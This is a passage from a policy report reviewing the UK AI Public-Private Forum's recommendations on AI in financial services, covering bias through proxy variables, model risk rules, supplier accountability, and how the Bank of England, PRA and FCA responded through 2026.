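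In October 2021 one member proposed embedding the second line of defence in the business areas and having a third line, such as compliance, at the centre. But compliance is normally part of the second line, and internal audit is the third. The proposal would put reviewers closest to the people they have to challenge, and it leaves the role of internal audit unexplained.

### Models from suppliers

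Suppliers use contracts to pass responsibility to their clients because they don't want to be liable for uses they can't control. Many clients also retrain the model on their own data, which changes it. The members contrast this with the European Commission's draft AI law of 2021, which would have held both supplier and client accountable for credit-scoring models. The members suggest contracts that give both sides duties, including regular monitoring of performance and outcomes.

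A contract can settle who pays for a failure, but the lender still has to answer to its regulators. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA's page on agentic AI keeps the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they build a system or buy it. The contract should therefore provide what the lender's head of credit needs to do the job, such as test results, warning of changes to the model and access to records after a complaint. If the supplier refuses, the lender should consider whether it can responsibly use the model. Similarly, when the members discussed software that claims to detect emotions from a customer's voice, they thought that a firm could not act on its results and simply reply, "this is what the model says".

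### Bias and proxy variables

Removing a protected characteristic such as sex from the data does not stop a model from treating men and women differently, because another feature can serve as a proxy, meaning it carries much of the same information.

Suppose, for example, that 40% of a lender's female applicants and 10% of its male applicants work part-time. The model never receives the applicant's sex, but it rejects half of part-time workers and a tenth of everyone else. The rejection rates are:

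Women: 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 10% = 26%

Men: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 10% = 14%

The members call it unrealistic to draw up a list of features for firms to exclude. Banning the use of working hours as a feature would not help much if the model could infer part-time work from the size and timing of salary payments. They say firms still have the burden of proving that no proxy leads to bias. Yet when they ask who should be responsible for removing bias, one option they give is for regulators to keep such a list and update it.

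Proving that no proxy exists is hardly more realistic, because many financial facts vary with age or sex. Comparing outcomes is more practical, but the lender needs to know applicants' sex to find the gap between 26% and 14%. The members recognise that firms may need protected data to measure fairness, and that handling it creates privacy risks.

The members also draw too simple a distinction between intended and unintended bias. They consider only unintended bias a concern, because every credit model is meant to favour people who are likely to repay, just as insurers charge more to riskier businesses. But the same decision can produce both kinds of bias. The invented lender intends to reject more part-time workers, and in doing so it unintentionally rejects more women. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful whatever the firm intended,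 unless the firm can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The lender would do better to ask whether part-time work predicts default, and whether another feature would predict it as well with a smaller gap between men and women.

Fairness has many definitions, and the members note that firms are more comfortable discussing fair processes than fair outcomes. The lender treats every part-time worker alike, so its process looks fair, but the outcomes for men and women differ. In October 2021 the members said regulators could usefully suggest measures and thresholds. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) summarises research suggesting that technical corrections for bias can reduce accuracy or affect bias against other groups, and need human review alongside them.

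### What an audit needs first

The members hope that audits and certificates will build trust in AI, but say auditors first need standards to apply. At the time, the industry had no agreed measures for AI and no standards for transparency or explainability. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the invented lender. One might fail the model because it rejects women more often, while the other passes it because it predicts default accurately for both sexes.

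The Forum's final report proposes high-level principles from regulators or standards bodies, with more detailed standards within each firm. It also proposes that the industry choose a small set of common measures, because a manager responsible for many models can't interpret a different set for each. An audit could cover the data as well as the model, checking the kind of details a data card records.

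Auditors also lack skills, and the members expected firms to need outside auditors and teams from several disciplines, at least at first. Consultancies were already selling AI audits in 2022, so a certificate from that time might show only that a model met the auditor's own criteria. The members did not settle who should issue certificates, for whom or for what purpose. They considered certifying AI practitioners as well as algorithms, though a qualified developer can still build a bad model.

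### Chatbots are not always low risk

The members want the amount of scrutiny to match the risk of each use. They rank consumer credit as high risk and chatbots as low risk. The principle is sensible, but "chatbot" is a term for how customers communicate with a system, and we can infer little from it about what the system can do. Giving opening hours is clearly a low-risk use of a lender's chatbot, but arranging a new loan or advising a customer whether to miss a payment is not.

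A generative chatbot's advice can be inconsistent as well as wrong, so two customers with the same debts could get opposite advice. According to A&O Shearman, the Mills Review warns that AI models may answer similar questions differently, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened.

Agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision, increases the risk further. Albu reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. If such an agent misunderstands a customer, the customer may owe money before anyone at the lender notices.

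The review expects firms to allow more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls on valuable or important ones. This is a better basis for ranking than the one in the members' example. The lender could let its chatbot send a copy of a statement without approval but require a person to approve any change to a repayment plan. It should also rank the system again whenever it gains a new power, even if the customer sees the same chat window.

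## What the regulators did with the recommendations

The Forum's members asked for eight things: clarity on how existing rules apply to AI, case studies, a list of high-risk uses, model risk rules like those in the United States, data standards for AI, further talks between regulators and firms, an industry body with a certification scheme, and international alignment. Nearly five years later, the authorities have at least partly met four of these requests, but the answers are scattered. Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal powers.

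Some of this work might have happened without the Forum. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* traces UK regulators' interest in the subject to a 2016 FCA paper on big data in insurance, and the Bank and the FCA ran their first joint survey of machine learning in 2019. The regulators acknowledged the Forum's influence most clearly in their discussion paper of October 2022.

### The discussion paper and the replies

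In DP5/22, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA wrote that they were publishing the paper "in response to the AIPPF final report". The Forum had made it clear that firms wanted regulators to support the safe adoption of AI. The regulators' other reasons included a government policy paper of July 2022 and new regulation abroad. Like the Forum, they divided the subject into data, models and governance, and they set out which existing requirements applied to each.

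The authorities asked three groups of questions in the paper: whether they should define AI in their rules, which benefits and risks they should prioritise, and whether current regulation was sufficient, unclear or an obstacle to using AI safely. They had already narrowed the options by describing their approach as largely limited to clarifying the existing framework and filling gaps.

The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which the FCA numbers FS23/6, reported the replies a year later, on 26 October 2023. The authorities received 54 responses, almost a quarter of them from industry bodies and a fifth from banks. Most respondents opposed a regulatory definition of AI. They thought it would soon be out of date, would cover too much or too little, and would tempt firms to design systems that fell just outside it. They preferred rules about outcomes for customers, whatever technology a firm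 uses. They also asked for guidance that regulators would keep updating, and complained that data regulation was fragmented.

The Forum's members had hoped the industry would agree on a small set of common measures, but many respondents were more sceptical and stressed that the right measures depend on the use. For detecting money laundering, they suggested precision, the share of flagged records that prove suspicious, and recall, the share of suspicious records that the system flags. If 100 payments are suspicious and a system flags 50 payments, of which 40 are suspicious, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. These figures may only measure how well the system agrees with the bank's staff, who rarely learn whether their suspicions were right.

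The feedback statement contains no policy proposals, and the authorities warned readers not to infer any from it. It is evidence of what the industry wanted in 2023, but weaker evidence of what the public wanted, since the authorities describe the respondents as regulated firms, trade bodies and non-financial businesses.

### Model risk rules

When the Forum met, the PRA's principles on model risk covered only stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in an imagined crisis. The members looked instead to SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on how banks develop, validate and govern all kinds of models.

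The PRA largely granted this request. In May 2023 it published SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, which took effect a year later. Its five principles cover:

- identifying models and classifying them by risk;
- governance;
- development, implementation and use;
- independent validation;
- measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

SS1/23 turns some of the Forum's advice into supervisory expectations for the banks in its scope. One example is the complete inventory, though the PRA expects it to cover all models, not only those that use AI. The PRA also expects a suitable senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk management. It wrote no separate principle for AI, but it tells banks to consider how explainable a model is when they assess its complexity.

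SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. It doesn't cover consumer lenders that aren't banks, or small banks without that permission. These firms could still use it as a template, and it would be a better one than the Forum's report because the PRA wrote it for supervision.

The Forum's influence is hard to judge. The PRA had published its stress-test principles in 2018 and began consulting on the principles in SS1/23 in June 2022, only four months after the Forum reported. The members therefore most likely strengthened the case for work that was already under way. SS1/23 is now the starting point for a UK bank, though a group that also has an American bank would need to check the current US guidance.

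Respondents to the discussion paper thought the PRA's principles were sufficient to cover AI but wanted some areas strengthened or clarified. They were particularly worried about models from outside suppliers, which had become much more common by 2026.

### What firms reported in 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth and latest joint survey in the series, reports that 86% of responding firms were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The regulators cautioned against direct comparisons with earlier years because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed.

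Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Among the systems that firms considered highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. These percentages are shares of systems rather than firms, and ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so a few heavy users' choices have a large effect on the totals.

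Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, but Wraight reports that the number of such systems rose. For both to be true, the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean that firms rely on AI for fewer important tasks.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on assurances from vendors and on contracts. And 54% said they had difficulty applying model risk principles to vendors' models. A lender can follow SS1/23 fully in its own development team and still be unable to validate a credit model it buys if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret.

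Firms have also found it easier to write policies than to check systems. In the 2024 survey, 84% had a person accountable for their use of AI. In 2026, DIGIT reports, 94% of those answering the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. The Forum's members had recommended both policies and monitoring.

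AI agents were hardly on the Forum's agenda, but 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey now use them. Most of these agents support human decisions. Only about two firms (2%) had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

### Parliament and the Mills Review

The authorities had collected views on AI for years when, in January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Committee said they were waiting to see what happened while consumers and the financial system faced serious risks. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to satisfy themselves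 that it is safe. The Forum had asked for much the same clarity in 2022.

The three bodies replied in April, and the FCA kept its basic position. In June, FOW (2026) quoted a blog post in which the FCA again ruled out new AI regulations. The FCA would rely on its governance expectations, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

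The industry was divided about how much guidance it wanted. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from the trade body TheCityUK, reports that some members favoured non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a problem. Their caution is understandable, because firms may copy an example even where it doesn't suit them.

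The Committee had also pressed the Treasury to designate the technology companies on which the financial system depends. The Treasury has since named four "critical third parties": the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Wraight notes that this oversight covers only resilience and leaves firms responsible for their own checks on suppliers. It might make a lender's cloud service less likely to fail, but it won't show whether the credit model running on that service treats applicants fairly.

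In the same month the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Sheldon Mills, who led it, was one of three people who signed the foreword to the 2022 discussion paper. According to A&O Shearman, the review made seven recommendations and left the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged. Within three to six months, the FCA will review its "perimeter", the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that don't. This could matter to lenders if customers start choosing loans through general-purpose AI assistants whose makers the FCA does not regulate.

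The review also gives firms a way to describe how much they have handed over to AI. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* sets out an "autonomy spectrum" of five roles. At one end, a person operates AI as a tool, as when an underwriter looks up a credit score. Further along, the person and the AI plan and act together. Further still, the AI compares options and makes recommendations. At the far end, people set limits and oversee the results. A lender could record each system's position on the spectrum in its inventory.

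### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026, within the Committee's deadline. According to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), it drew them from its supervision of firms, its talks with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with FCA support. A Latham & Watkins note in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

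Governance is the clearest overlap with the Forum's report. According to a media alert relayed by Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The Forum's members had given advice on all three. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, whereas the members had concentrated on how contracts divide responsibility between supplier and client. Even a well-drafted contract is little help if the supplier stops trading and the lender has no other way to assess applications.

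The biggest difference is the Consumer Duty, which was not yet in force when the Forum reported. The members noticed that firms preferred to discuss fair processes, but the Duty requires firms to look at results. Suppose a lender's model treats every missed payment alike, and so cuts the credit limits of recently bereaved customers, who miss more payments than usual. The lender may have followed most of the Forum's advice, with good data, a validated model and a clear explanation for each customer. Under the Duty, it should also find out whether these customers are faring worse than others and whether it could do something about that.

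Lawyers disagree about how useful the examples are. Latham & Watkins expect closer supervision and advise firms to compare each of their AI uses with the good and poor practices and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn enforcement could follow, since the FCA has found failings at more than 200 companies. But Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

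Both views could be right. A firm can learn from the examples what the FCA dislikes and still not know how much monitoring is enough. The Mills Review's recommendation to clarify "reasonable steps" for senior managers suggests that this question was still open in July. The safest course for a lender is to treat the examples as a list of questions a supervisor may ask, because matching a good example does not guarantee compliance with the rules.

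In November the FCA (2026) launched a separate platform with real examples of AI adoption across the industry. It is meant to help firms identify trends and opportunities, so it is more useful for learning what competitors are doing than for deciding whether a credit model meets the rules.

On 24 November the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That is a wider audience than the Forum had in mind when it discussed suppliers mainly as parties to a contract. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently with customers. Lenders would presumably have to tell customers when an AI agent is arranging their loan.

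### Talks resumed, but other requests stalled

The Forum's members wanted regulators and firms to keep talking. The Bank of England reported that respondents to the discussion paper agreed and suggested the Forum as a template. In May 2025, more than three and a half years after the Forum's last meeting, the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium. Harriet Rees of Starling Bank has belonged to both groups. The Consortium's minutes are a good source on the problems practitioners are discussing now, but they create no obligations.

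The UK authorities do not appear to have published a list of high-risk uses. Firms decide for themselves which systems are highly material, so two lenders with similar credit models could rate them differently. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The request for international alignment has also made little progress, since a lender with customers in both places must follow a detailed AI law in the EU and general financial rules in the UK.

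There is no sign of the data standards that the forum's members proposed, such as a version of BCBS 239 with data cards, or of the proposed industry body and its certification scheme. In 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA accepted that industry standards or codes of conduct could complement regulation, but they didn't offer to create them.

### Which document to consult now

A lender with a consumer credit model should start with the FCA's practice page, last updated on 1 December 2026, and then read SS1/23 if it is a bank within scope. In the table, "not shown" means that the work came after the Forum's report but there is no clear evidence that the report prompted it.

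| Request | Status | Link to the Forum | Where to look now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity on existing rules | Partly met | Stated in the 2022 discussion paper; not shown for later work | FCA practice page |
| Case studies | Met in October 2026 | Not shown | FCA practice page |
| List of high-risk uses | Not found | None | FCA page on agentic AI, for agents only |
| Model risk rules like SR 11-7 | Met for banks with internal models | Not shown; earlier work existed | SS1/23 |
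| AI data standards | Not found | None | BCBS 239, for large banks |
| Continued dialogue | Met in May 2025 | Respondents in 2023 named the Forum as a template | AI Consortium minutes |
| Industry body and certification | Not found | None | No equivalent |
| International alignment | Not found | None | The law of each country where the firm lends |
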